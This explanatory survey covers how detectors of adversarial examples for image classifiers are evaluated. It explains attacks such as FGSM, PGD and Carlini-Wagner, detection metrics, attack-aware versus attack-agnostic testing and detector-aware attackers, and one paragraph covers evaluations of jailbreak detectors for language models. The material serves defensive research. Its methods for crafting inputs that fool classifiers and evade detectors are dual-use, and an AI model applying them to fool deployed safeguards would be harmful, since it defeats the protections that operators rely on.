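# Attack-Aware and Attack-Agnostic Evaluation of Adversarial Example Detectors

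## What does an adversarial example detector do, and how is it scored?

An adversarial example detector is a program that runs beside a machine-learning classifier and decides, for each input, whether someone has altered it to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns images, though the same problem arises in malware detection and speech recognition. Researchers score a detector by running it on a mixture of clean and altered inputs and counting its mistakes. The score depends heavily on whether the detector was trained on examples of the attack used in the test (attack-aware) or not (attack-agnostic).

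### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. Very small changes to x can change the label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the GoogLeNet classifier mislabel a photograph by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it, including its settings, is called an attack.

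For an image x with true label y, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, write the attacker's problem as a constrained optimisation:

> minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ < ε

The attacker looks for the image x′ closest to x that the classifier f gets wrong, within a distance ε of x. This distance ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. The attack succeeds with any wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) studies the harder, targeted version, in which the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and requires f(x′) = t.

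The subscript p specifies the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. If the change δ = x′ − x has entries δ₁, …, δₙ, its p-norm is (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry, so an attack with a budget in this norm can alter every pixel, each by up to the full budget.

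The choice of norm can reverse which of two changes to an image counts as larger. CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 0.03125, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, produces a change of 0.03 in L-infinity, 1.7 in L2 and 96 in L1. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 produces a change of 1 in all three norms. The second change is 32 times larger than the first in L-infinity but 96 times smaller in L1, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified.

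Budgets also vary widely between papers. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments to changes of at most 16 brightness levels per pixel, because viewers perceive these as slight noise, if at all. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) allow an L-infinity budget of up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, or about 76 levels, which they describe as relatively strong. Larger perturbations make it easier to fool the classifier, but Granese and colleagues found that detectors also recognise them more easily than small ones. A detector's high score at a budget of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that it would perform well at 0.03.

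A detector's scores also depend on whether failed attacks count as adversarial examples. The condition f(x′) ≠ y is hard to optimise directly, so many attacks instead maximise the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. This often fails to change the label. In the experiments of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, one network still classified 56% of house-number images correctly after the simplest of their attacks. Kurakin and colleagues call every output of an attack an "adversarial image", successful or not. Granese and colleagues discard the failures before scoring, and so do Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review with its own experiments. Discarding them fits the definition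 better, because the definition requires the classifier to be wrong.

### The attacks

The same few attacks recur throughout the literature on detectors. Most are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute the gradient of the loss. The gradient shows which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, and how steeply.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). Every pixel moves by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
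- The basic iterative method (BIM), due to Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that step at a smaller size and clips the image after each repetition so that no pixel strays more than ε from its original value.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.
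- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary and repeats until the label changes. It has no fixed budget, and on ImageNet photographs its perturbations were about ten times smaller than those of FGSM.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖ₚ + c · g(x + δ), where g drops to zero or below once the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. The attack searches for the smallest weight c that still works, which makes it slow and its perturbations very small.
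- AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs two self-tuning versions of PGD, a minimal-distance attack called FAB, and Square Attack, and takes the worst result for the classifier. The user has no parameters to set.
- Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, needs no gradients. It tries square-shaped changes at random positions and uses the classifier's output scores to search for ones that help.
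- The spatial transformation attack rotates and shifts the image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, showed that this is enough to fool good classifiers. No norm budget applies; Granese and colleagues instead limit it on CIFAR-10 to rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of 8 pixels.

Attacks that work in a similar way form an attack family. FGSM is a one-step gradient attack, BIM and PGD are iterative gradient attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimal-distance attacks, and Square Attack is query-based. AutoAttack spans several families, and spatial transformation belongs to none of them.

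### Where the detector sits

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe the detector as a third party that rejects adversarial inputs and lets clean ones through. In the usual arrangement the classifier is already trained and nobody modifies it. An input then goes through four steps:

1. The classifier processes the input x and computes a label.
2. The detector computes a score s(x) from the input itself, from the classifier's internal activations or from its output. A higher score means a more suspicious input.
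3. The detector compares s(x) with a threshold that the operator chose beforehand.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the system rejects the input. Otherwise it releases the classifier's label.

A detector does not recover the correct label. Other work pursues that goal by trying to build classifiers that answer correctly under attack. Standard scoring also assumes that the attacker targets the classifier and does not know about the detector, as Granese and colleagues state openly. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both at once.

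Detectors differ in what they learn from. A supervised detector trains on clean inputs and labelled adversarial examples. Ben Hmida and Khan, for instance, label clean inputs 0 and adversarial ones 1, train an ordinary two-class model, and use its estimated probability of "adversarial" as the score. A clean-only detector learns what normal inputs look like and flags whatever departs from that. The literature usually calls this kind "unsupervised", and *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using it, which are better generalisation and less computation.

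It can be hard to tell whether a detector is supervised. Lee and colleagues' detector is supervised, even though it measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of clean training images. It takes these distances from several layers of the network, and a small model trained on both clean and adversarial examples sets the weight of each layer.

### From scores to error rates

Take adversarial as the positive class. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, and a researcher tests it on 100 clean and 100 adversarial images:

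| Flag the image if its score is | Clean images flagged (FPR) | Adversarial images flagged (TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (1%) | 40 (40%) |
| 4 or more | 5 (5%) | 85 (85%) |
| 3 or more | 25 (25%) | 95 (95%) |
| 2 or more | 55 (55%) | 99 (99%) |
| 1 or more | 100 (100%) | 100 (100%) |

The last row shows that a detector can't be judged by its TPR alone, because a detector that flags every input has a perfect TPR. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), two detectors for images of handwritten digits come close to this at the largest perturbation scales. Their TPR is 100% at every scale tested, but their FPR rises from under 3% at small scales to about 80% at the largest.

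Three summary figures are common, and the table yields all of them.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. More simply, it is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. The 100 adversarial and 100 clean images in the example form 10,000 pairs. Counting ties as half, the adversarial image scores higher in 9,457.5 of them, so the AUROC is 94.6%.

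FPR at 95% TPR is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of adversarial ones. In the example it is 25%, and lower is better. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector catches when the threshold is set to flag only 1% of clean ones. In the example it is 40%. A detector that assigned scores at random would get an AUROC of 50%, an FPR at 95% TPR of 95% and a TPR at 1% FPR of 1%.

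The same detector scores 94.6%, 25% and 40%, and the first figure looks far better than the other two. Which one matters depends on the traffic. If a service receives a million images a day and 1,000 of them are adversarial, the threshold that catches 950 attacks also rejects 249,750 clean images. The strictest threshold reduces the false alarms to 9,990 but catches only 400 attacks. Ben Hmida and Khan report both fixed-rate figures because a security system has to run at a low false positive rate. AUROC is still more common as the main metric. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses it because it needs no threshold, and also reports accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

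A detector can have a good AUROC and still be far from usable. The clearest recent evidence comes from detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training, so it applies to image detectors only by analogy. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), the detection rate for one attack family against the Llama-2 model rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. With a different model, Mistral, redrawing the detector's reference examples could move the detection rate for the same family anywhere between 0% and 100%. Changing the random seed produced the same swing, but the overall AUROC changed relatively little across those runs.

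A weakness of low-FPR figures is that they rest on very few inputs. Ben Hmida and Khan test each CIFAR-10 attack on 200 clean and 200 adversarial inputs. A 1% false positive rate is then only two clean images, so one unusual image can move the threshold.

The two figures also require the defender to know different things. A defender can set a threshold for 1% FPR using only clean inputs, which any defender has. Setting one for 95% TPR takes labelled adversarial examples, and in a published test these come from the attack being tested. FPR at 95% TPR is therefore fair for comparing detectors on a benchmark, but a defender facing an unfamiliar attack could not find that threshold, even with a clean-only detector.

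### Which class is "positive"?

Papers disagree on whether adversarial or clean inputs count as positive, and the choice changes what some of the scores mean. Granese and colleagues, Ben Hmida and Khan, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) count adversarial inputs as positive. MEAD also does, but it groups attacks by norm and budget, and counts an image as a true positive only if the detector flags every successful attack on it in the group. Lee and colleagues count clean inputs as positive, a convention from the related problem of detecting inputs unlike the training data.

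AUROC stays the same whichever class is called positive, because swapping the two classes and reversing the direction of the score leaves the same pairs in the same order. The fixed-rate figures do change. In Lee and colleagues' paper, "TNR at TPR 95%" is the share of abnormal inputs the detector catches (the true negative rate) while it lets 95% of normal ones through. With adversarial as positive, that is TPR at 5% FPR, or 85% in the example above. For the same detector and images, "FPR at 95% TPR" would be 25% under MEAD's convention and 15% under Lee's.

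Even careful authors sometimes confuse the true negative rate with AUROC. Lee and colleagues report in their introduction that their detector raised the true negative rate on Carlini-Wagner examples from 82.9% to 95.8%. Their results section and table give almost the same numbers, 82.2% and 95.8%, as AUROC for the same attack, network type and dataset.

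## What do attack-aware and attack-agnostic mean?

The defender has examples of the test attack while building the detector in the attack-aware setting, but not in the attack-agnostic setting. Papers often don't state which setting they use. Granese and colleagues complain that researchers usually validate detectors by assuming a single, implicitly known attack.

### The two definitions

Let S be the set of attacks whose examples the defender used while building the detector, and let a be the attack in the test.

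- The test is attack-aware if a is in S.
- The test is attack-agnostic if a is not in S. If S contains other attacks, this is a cross-attack test. If S is empty, the detector is clean-only.

In an attack-aware test, the detector is trained on examples of the attack it will be tested on, but the training and test images should still be different.

"Used" has to cover every stage of the work, including choosing features and tuning settings. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, uses adversarial examples to identify the features that matter for detection. Its cross-attack test therefore takes those examples from one attack and the test examples from another. The paper sets the detection threshold on clean images alone, at a target false positive rate of 2%.

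A threshold that depends on the training attack can fail on a new one even when the scores still separate clean from adversarial inputs, and AUROC does not show this failure. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021), a detector trained on FGSM could still tell the weakest PGD examples tested from clean images, but it labelled nearly every input clean because its scores for "adversarial" were all extremely low.

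Both definitions apply to a pairing of a detector with a test attack, so the same detector can have attack-aware and attack-agnostic results in one table. Some authors instead use "attack-agnostic" for a kind of detector. In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022) argue that detection is an open-set problem, meaning that the test can contain kinds of input that were absent from training. They say that most detectors treat it as a closed-set problem, and that training on a fixed list of attacks biases them toward those attacks.

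### What papers call them

Almost every paper has its own names for the two settings. Lee and colleagues call them "known attack" and "unknown attack". For the known-attack results, they trained a separate detector on each of four attacks. For the unknown-attack results, they trained one detector on FGSM and tested it on all four. The FGSM column in the unknown-attack results, marked "seen", is therefore attack-aware, and it repeats the known-attack figure in 17 of 18 rows. An average across all the unknown-attack results would wrongly include it.

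Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) use the terms closest to the ones here in *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, where they distinguish "attack-aware" from "attack-unaware" black-box detection. They consider the attack-unaware case more practical because a defender usually has no information about the attacker's strategy. However, some of their attack-unaware tests also change the network. In these, the detector learned from attacks on ShuffleNet and was tested on attacks on ResNet, so part of any drop in detection performance could come from the change of network.

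Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, name the settings after the training method. If the defender knows the type of attack, they train a "fully supervised" detector. If the defender doesn't know it, which they consider more realistic, they fit an "unsupervised" detector to clean inputs. They call the setting "partially supervised" when they train a detector on FGSM and test it on other attacks. These names are easy to misread because "supervised" describes how a detector learns and doesn't specify which attack it is tested on.

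*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses the newest pair of names, "standard" and "cross-attack". Its detector measures how strongly a model that matches images with text responds to a fixed list of text prompts.

| Source | Attack-aware | Attack-agnostic | Detector's training data in the attack-agnostic test |
|---|---|---|---|
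| Lee and colleagues | Known attack | Unknown attack | Clean inputs and FGSM |
| Mao and colleagues | Attack-aware black-box | Attack-unaware black-box | Clean inputs and FGSM or BIM |
| Wójcik and colleagues | Fully supervised | Partially supervised | Clean inputs and FGSM |
| Wójcik and colleagues | Fully supervised | Unsupervised | Clean inputs only |
| Ben Hmida and Khan | Intra-attack, multi-attack | Cross-threat | Clean inputs and either white-box or black-box attacks |
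| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Standard | Cross-attack | Clean inputs and PGD |

The sparse-autoencoder paper also uses "in-domain" and "cross-domain", which describe whether the images come from the same dataset, regardless of the attack.

### The steps between the extremes

A defender may know the attack exactly, know roughly what kind it is, or know nothing about it. From most knowledge to least, the usual steps are:

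1. **Same attack, same budget.** Only the images differ between training and test.
2. **Same attack, another budget.** The defender knows the procedure but not its strength.
3. **A mixture that includes the test attack.** The defender has examples of every attack in the test but doesn't know which will come.
4. **A held-out attack.** The defender has examples of related attacks, for instance PGD when the test uses a version of PGD with momentum.
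5. **A held-out family.** Nothing in the training data works like the test attack.
6. **Clean data only.** The defender has no adversarial examples at all.

A change of budget is a borderline case. An attack includes its settings, so PGD at a new budget is strictly an unseen attack, but papers rarely count it as one.

The label "cross-attack" can refer to testing on either a held-out attack or a held-out family of attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained on PGD and tested on four other attacks. One of them, MI-FGSM, is PGD with momentum, run with the same budget, step size and number of steps. Another, Flow, warps the image instead of adding a perturbation to its pixel values. Their AutoAttack test on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, used a fallback mode of 20 iterative steps, which makes it fairly similar to PGD too. An average over such attacks mixes easy transfers with hard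 ones, so the results are best read separately for each attack.

In their cross-threat test, Ben Hmida and Khan hold out a whole group of attacks at once. They train on white-box attacks and test on black-box ones, then do the reverse. This is stricter than holding out a single attack, but the groups are based on what the attacker can access, and attacks from different groups can still work in similar ways. For example, SPSA, one of their black-box attacks, estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs and then follows it much as PGD does.

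They also trained one detector on a mixture of all six of their image attacks and tested it on each. They call this "multi-attack robustness" rather than "attack-agnostic", because the detector gets examples of every attack during training. They are right, since every test attack is in S, which makes the test attack-aware by definition. The defender doesn't know which attack will come but knows it will be one of the six, so the result is no evidence about a seventh. In their data, the mixture was no harder than a single attack. Accuracy was at least 99.75% on every attack, compared with 96.75% to 99% for detectors trained and tested on one.

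### Detection as a hypothesis test

Statistical theory shows what the defender loses by not knowing the attack. Suppose the detector measures a single number x for each input. The null hypothesis is that the input is clean, in which case x has probability density p₀. The alternative is that it comes from attack A, in which case x has density p_A. If the defender knows p_A, the alternative is "simple": one fully specified distribution. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, then gives the best possible test. Compute the likelihood ratio

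> L(x) = p_A(x) / p₀(x)

and flag the input if L(x) is above a threshold. No other test based on x catches more of attack A at the same false positive rate.

Defenders train a supervised detector to approximate this test from examples. If the training set has equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs and the loss is the usual two-class one, the detector's ideal output is L/(1 + L). This output rises whenever L rises, so any threshold on L has an equivalent threshold on the output.

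If the defender doesn't know the attack, the alternative hypothesis is "composite", meaning that it contains a set of possible distributions. A test that is best against every distribution in the set is called uniformly most powerful. Usually no such test exists, and a small example shows why.

Suppose a detector's score x on clean inputs follows N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Attack A shifts the score up to N(2, 1), and attack B shifts it down to N(−2, 1). For attack A the likelihood ratio is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best rule flags high scores. At a 5% false positive rate, that rule is x > 1.645. It catches 63.9% of A but only about 0.01% of B, and the AUROC is 92.1% for A and 7.9% for B. The best rule against B at the same false positive rate is x < −1.645, so no single rule is best against both attacks.

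An AUROC of 7.9% is much worse than chance. The score separates B from clean inputs as well as it separates A, but in the wrong direction. A defender who has only had examples of A cannot know to reverse it. Real detectors can fail in the same way. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, an older detector had an AUROC of 96.8% on BIM examples after training on BIM and 3.1% after training on FGSM.

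If the defender trains on an equal mixture of A and B, the likelihood ratio becomes e^(−2) · cosh(2x), which grows as x moves away from zero in either direction. The best rule at 5% false positives is |x| > 1.96. It catches 51.6% of each attack, and the AUROC is 85.5%. This rule has the highest average detection rate over the two attacks, so no rule with the same false positive rate can catch more than 51.6% of both. The detection rate is therefore 12.3 percentage points lower than when the defender knows which of the two familiar attacks will come.

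The mixture rule fails against an attack whose scores tend to lie closer to zero than clean scores. Attack C, for example, produces scores distributed as N(0, 0.25), with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mixture rule catches fewer than one in ten thousand of these, with an AUROC of 29.5%. A defender who knew about C would instead flag scores very near zero, but would still catch only 10%. The table gives the share of each attack that each rule catches, with the AUROC in brackets.

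| Rule, at 5% false positives | Best against | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x above 1.645 | A | 63.9% (92.1%) | 0.01% (7.9%) | 0.05% (50.0%) |
| x above 1.96 or below −1.96 | Equal mixture of A and B | 51.6% (85.5%) | 51.6% (85.5%) | 0.01% (29.5%) |
| x between −0.063 and 0.063 | C | 0.7% (14.5%) | 0.7% (14.5%) | 10.0% (70.5%) |

Attack C is plausible because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a classifier can be highly confident about an abnormal input far from its decision boundary. A detector that flags low-confidence inputs would rate such an input as more normal than many clean ones.

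A detection rate can fall because the defender doesn't know the attack or because the attack is weaker and so harder to detect. In the same example, suppose the attacker halves the strength of attack A, so that its scores follow N(1, 1). The rule x > 1.645 now catches only 25.9%. The likelihood ratio still rises with x, so a defender who knew the new strength could do no better, and the whole fall comes from the attack being weaker. To measure how much not knowing an attack lowers detection, a researcher has to keep the test attack fixed and compare a detector trained on it with one trained on something else. Lee and colleagues' table allows this comparison because each attack appears in both halves.

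The six steps above are ordered by how much the defender knows, but detection rates need not follow the same order, because training on the wrong attack can be worse than training on no attack. A defender with only clean data could flag scores that are improbable for clean inputs, which here gives the rule |x| > 1.96 again. That rule catches 51.6% of attack B, while the detector trained on A catches almost none. Real detectors use many measurements and have to estimate every distribution from samples, so these exact figures don't apply to them.

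### Why attack-aware is the weakest setting

The attack-aware setting is the least demanding test of a defender, because the defender has examples of the exact attack it will face. Mao and colleagues call attack-aware detection the "first and simplest" of their scenarios.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no detector that uses the same measurements can do better against attack A than the one built from A's true distribution. An ideal attack-aware result is therefore an upper bound on what the defender can achieve with less knowledge. Trained detectors only approximate this ideal, so training on a different attack sometimes gives a slightly better result. For one network, the detector proposed by Lee and colleagues had an AUROC of 87.31% on Carlini-Wagner examples after training on that attack, and 87.95% after training on FGSM.

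### What the attacker knows

In all of these settings the attacker may be ignoring the detector. What the attacker knows about the detector is a separate question from what the defender knows about the attack, and papers often run the two together. Mao and colleagues set out three scenarios in order of difficulty:

- In attack-aware black-box detection, the defender knows the attack and trains on examples of it.
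- In attack-unaware black-box detection, the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.
- In white-box detection, the attacker knows the detector's design and parameters and can build an attack to fool it.

The defender knows less in attack-unaware detection than in attack-aware detection, and the attacker knows more in white-box detection. Either change can happen without the other, which a single scale from easy to hard doesn't show.

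*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) separates what a detector assumes about the attack from what the attacker knows about the detector. Its detector, Argos, regenerates parts of an image from the classifier's predicted label and checks whether the result still matches the original. The paper makes no assumption about the attack method and considers two attackers, both with full knowledge of the classifier. The black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector and tries only to fool the classifier. The white-box attacker also knows the detector's weights, though not the random choices it makes at test time, and tries to fool both.

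"Black-box" therefore has two meanings in this literature. Kiani and colleagues, like Mao and colleagues, use it to mean that the attacker doesn't know the detector. Ben Hmida and Khan use it for attacks that work without access to the classifier's internals. An ordinary PGD attack is black-box in the first sense and white-box in the second.

The table below combines the two kinds of knowledge.

| | Attacker does not know the detector | Attacker knows the detector |
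|---|---|---|
| **Defender has examples of the test attack** | "Known attack" (Lee and colleagues); "attack-aware black-box" (Mao and colleagues); "standard" (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | The defender trains on attacks made to evade the detector; the attacker can then adapt to the retrained detector |
| **Defender has no examples of the test attack** | "Unknown attack" (Lee and colleagues); "attack-unaware black-box" (Mao and colleagues); "cross-attack" (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | *GraphRectify*, where the detector learns from PGD with 10 steps and faces four attacks that target it as well as the classifier |

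One of the four attacks in *GraphRectify* is 20-step PGD with the same budget as in training. It is similar to the training attack, but it is a different procedure because it is also designed to evade the detector.

Researchers disagree about which column is realistic. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, argues that a realistic attacker knows the classifier but not the detector, because the best type of classifier for a task may be common knowledge, while the attacker may have no natural way to query the detector. This argument is weaker for a service that visibly rejects suspicious inputs, because the attacker can learn the detector's decision from each rejection.

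The choice of column matters a great deal, because detectors that do well against attackers who ignore them often fail against detector-aware ones. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Call a detector robust on an image at distance ε if the system gives the right label to the clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr proved that anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects anything. It works as follows:

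1. Take an input x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from a clean image x. If the detector accepts x̂, output the label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any image that it accepts, and output that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The label is always right, because any image the search finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, where the detector correctly labels every image it accepts. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. Detection is therefore easier than classification only by a factor of two in perturbation size, apart from the computation the search needs.

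The main reservation is that the search is intractable for a deep network. A detector's strong results could therefore be real, because robust classification might be easier with unlimited computing time. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the limit seems to be a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples already reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images but do much worse on new ones. Systems with mathematically guaranteed error rates also fit the theorem closely. A guaranteed classifier with 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 implies a detector with 39% at 8/255, and the best guaranteed detector Tramèr cites reached 37%.

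Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. The results of 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, the CIFAR-10 results of Lee and colleagues' detector at an L-infinity budget of 20/255 imply a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best known classifier had 59%. These figures use scores on a few fixed attacks as an estimate of the worst case over all attacks, which most of the papers had not tested. The measured scores can still be accurate, but the comparison is evidence against reading them as robustness to every attack within the budget. This applies to cross-attack scores as much as to attack-aware ones, since a held-out attack is still a fixed attack.

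## How is a supervised detector trained and tested on a single attack?

In attack-aware tests, researchers usually fit a separate detector for each attack, so a results table with four attacks describes four detectors. Much of the procedure comes from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) built on the same framework, and Lee and colleagues followed both papers.

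### The procedure step by step

1. Train the classifier and freeze its weights.
2. Take clean images from outside the classifier's training set, usually the dataset's own test set, and keep the ones that the classifier labels correctly.
3. Divide these images into a part for training the detector and a part for testing it.
4. Run the attack on every image and keep the results that change the classifier's label.
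5. Make a noisy copy of each clean image by adding random noise about as large as the attack's change.
6. Run all the images through the classifier and compute features, a few numbers that summarise how it processed each image.
7. Fit a small model on the training part, with adversarial images as one class and clean and noisy images as the other. This is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
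8. Tune the remaining settings by cross-validation inside the training part.
9. Score the detector on the test part, which holds different images altered by the same attack.

Feinman and colleagues attack only images that the classifier labels correctly, because an attacker gains nothing by altering an image it already gets wrong. The images should come from outside the classifier's training set because many detectors compare an input with the training images. A training image would be at distance zero from itself in that set, but its attacked copy would not be at distance zero from any image there. The detector could learn this difference, which would not help it detect attacks on new images.

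Not every paper removes failed attacks. The training algorithm that Ma and colleagues print, for example, has no step for it.

The negative class includes noisy copies because classifiers usually tolerate random noise, so a detector shouldn't treat every disturbed image as an attack. Feinman and colleagues scale the noise so that its average L2 size matches the attack's. For attacks that push a few pixels to their minimum or maximum, they instead flip the same number of randomly chosen pixels. The "harmless" label is only roughly right, because noise can also cause errors. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it lowered their classifier's accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%, so many images in the negative class were misclassified because of the noise.

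The division into training and test images varies a great deal:

| Source | For training the detector | For testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 80% of correctly labelled test-set images | 20% |
| Lee and colleagues | 10% of test-set images | 90% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | 70% of test-set images | 30% |
| Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues | 800 clean and 800 adversarial inputs per attack | 200 clean and 200 adversarial inputs per attack |

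On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' split gives about 1,000 images for training and 9,000 for testing. Ma and colleagues' classifier got 84.56% of the 10,000 test images right, so their split gives about 6,765 for training and 1,691 for testing. Lee and colleagues' split gives the detector less to learn from but makes the final score more precise. Lee and colleagues tune the detector by nested cross-validation, using only the 10% of images meant for training. They divide these images into folds, choose settings on some folds and check the choice on others.

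### Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues' detector has two features. Kernel density measures how closely an input resembles the training images of the class that the classifier assigns to it. Let φ(x) be the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, t the predicted class, and Xₜ the training images of that class. Then

> KD(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the images xᵢ in Xₜ

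A training image adds nearly 1 to the sum if it is close to x and nearly 0 if it is far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. With σ = 1, the density is 0.50 for three training images at distances 0.5, 1 and 1, and 0.05 for three at distances 1.5, 2 and 2. The idea is that an attack can push an image across the boundary into class t without bringing it close to real members of that class.

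Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the classifier's answer varies when some of its neurons are missing. Dropout is a training technique that switches off neurons at random, and Feinman and colleagues leave it on at test time. They run the same image T = 50 times, collect the vectors of class probabilities y₁, …, y_T with mean ȳ, and compute

> U(x) = (1/T) · Σ yᵢ·yᵢ − ȳ·ȳ

This is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If every run is certain of the same class, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of one class and the other half are certain of another, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

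Neither formula uses adversarial examples, but the logistic regression learns a weight for each feature from labelled examples, and the sign of the uncertainty weight depends on the attack. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of BIM: BIM-A, which stops as soon as the label changes, and BIM-B, which continues well afterwards. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of BIM-A examples but only 4.0% of BIM-B examples. Density was lower in 76.4% of BIM-A examples and 98.8% of BIM-B examples. A detector should therefore learn to associate adversarial examples with high uncertainty if it is trained on BIM-A, and with low uncertainty if it is trained on BIM-B.

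A detector can learn the wrong sign for a feature's weight even when it is trained and tested on the same attack. Ma and colleagues trained a detector that used only uncertainty on BIM-B examples of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and its AUROC on further BIM-B examples was 25.5%. A logistic regression with one feature can only rank inputs in rising or falling order of that feature, so this detector had learned the worse of the two orders. A few extreme feature values can cause this error.

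Feinman and colleagues' abstract calls their method "oblivious to the attack algorithm". This is true of the two features, but the logistic regression that weights them was fitted to examples of all their attacks pooled together. Their AUROC of 85.5% on CIFAR-10 is therefore an attack-aware result for a mixture, because every test attack was in the training data. Ma and colleagues, and later Aldahdooh and colleagues, refitted the detector for one attack at a time. Lee and colleagues compare their own method with a variant that uses the classifier's highest class probability instead of dropout uncertainty, so their baseline scores are for a slightly different detector.

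### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The data around two points can be equally dense but arranged very differently. Ma and colleagues give the example of a normal and an adversarial point that both have a kernel density of 0.92. Instead of density, their detector estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), roughly the number of independent directions in which the data spread out around a point.

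The definition starts from how volume grows. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, or 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, or 2³. The exponent is the dimension, so growth from volume V₁ at radius r₁ to V₂ at r₂ implies a dimension of ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁). LID applies the same reasoning with the share of data points within a given distance in place of volume. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

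> LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹, summed over i = 1, …, k

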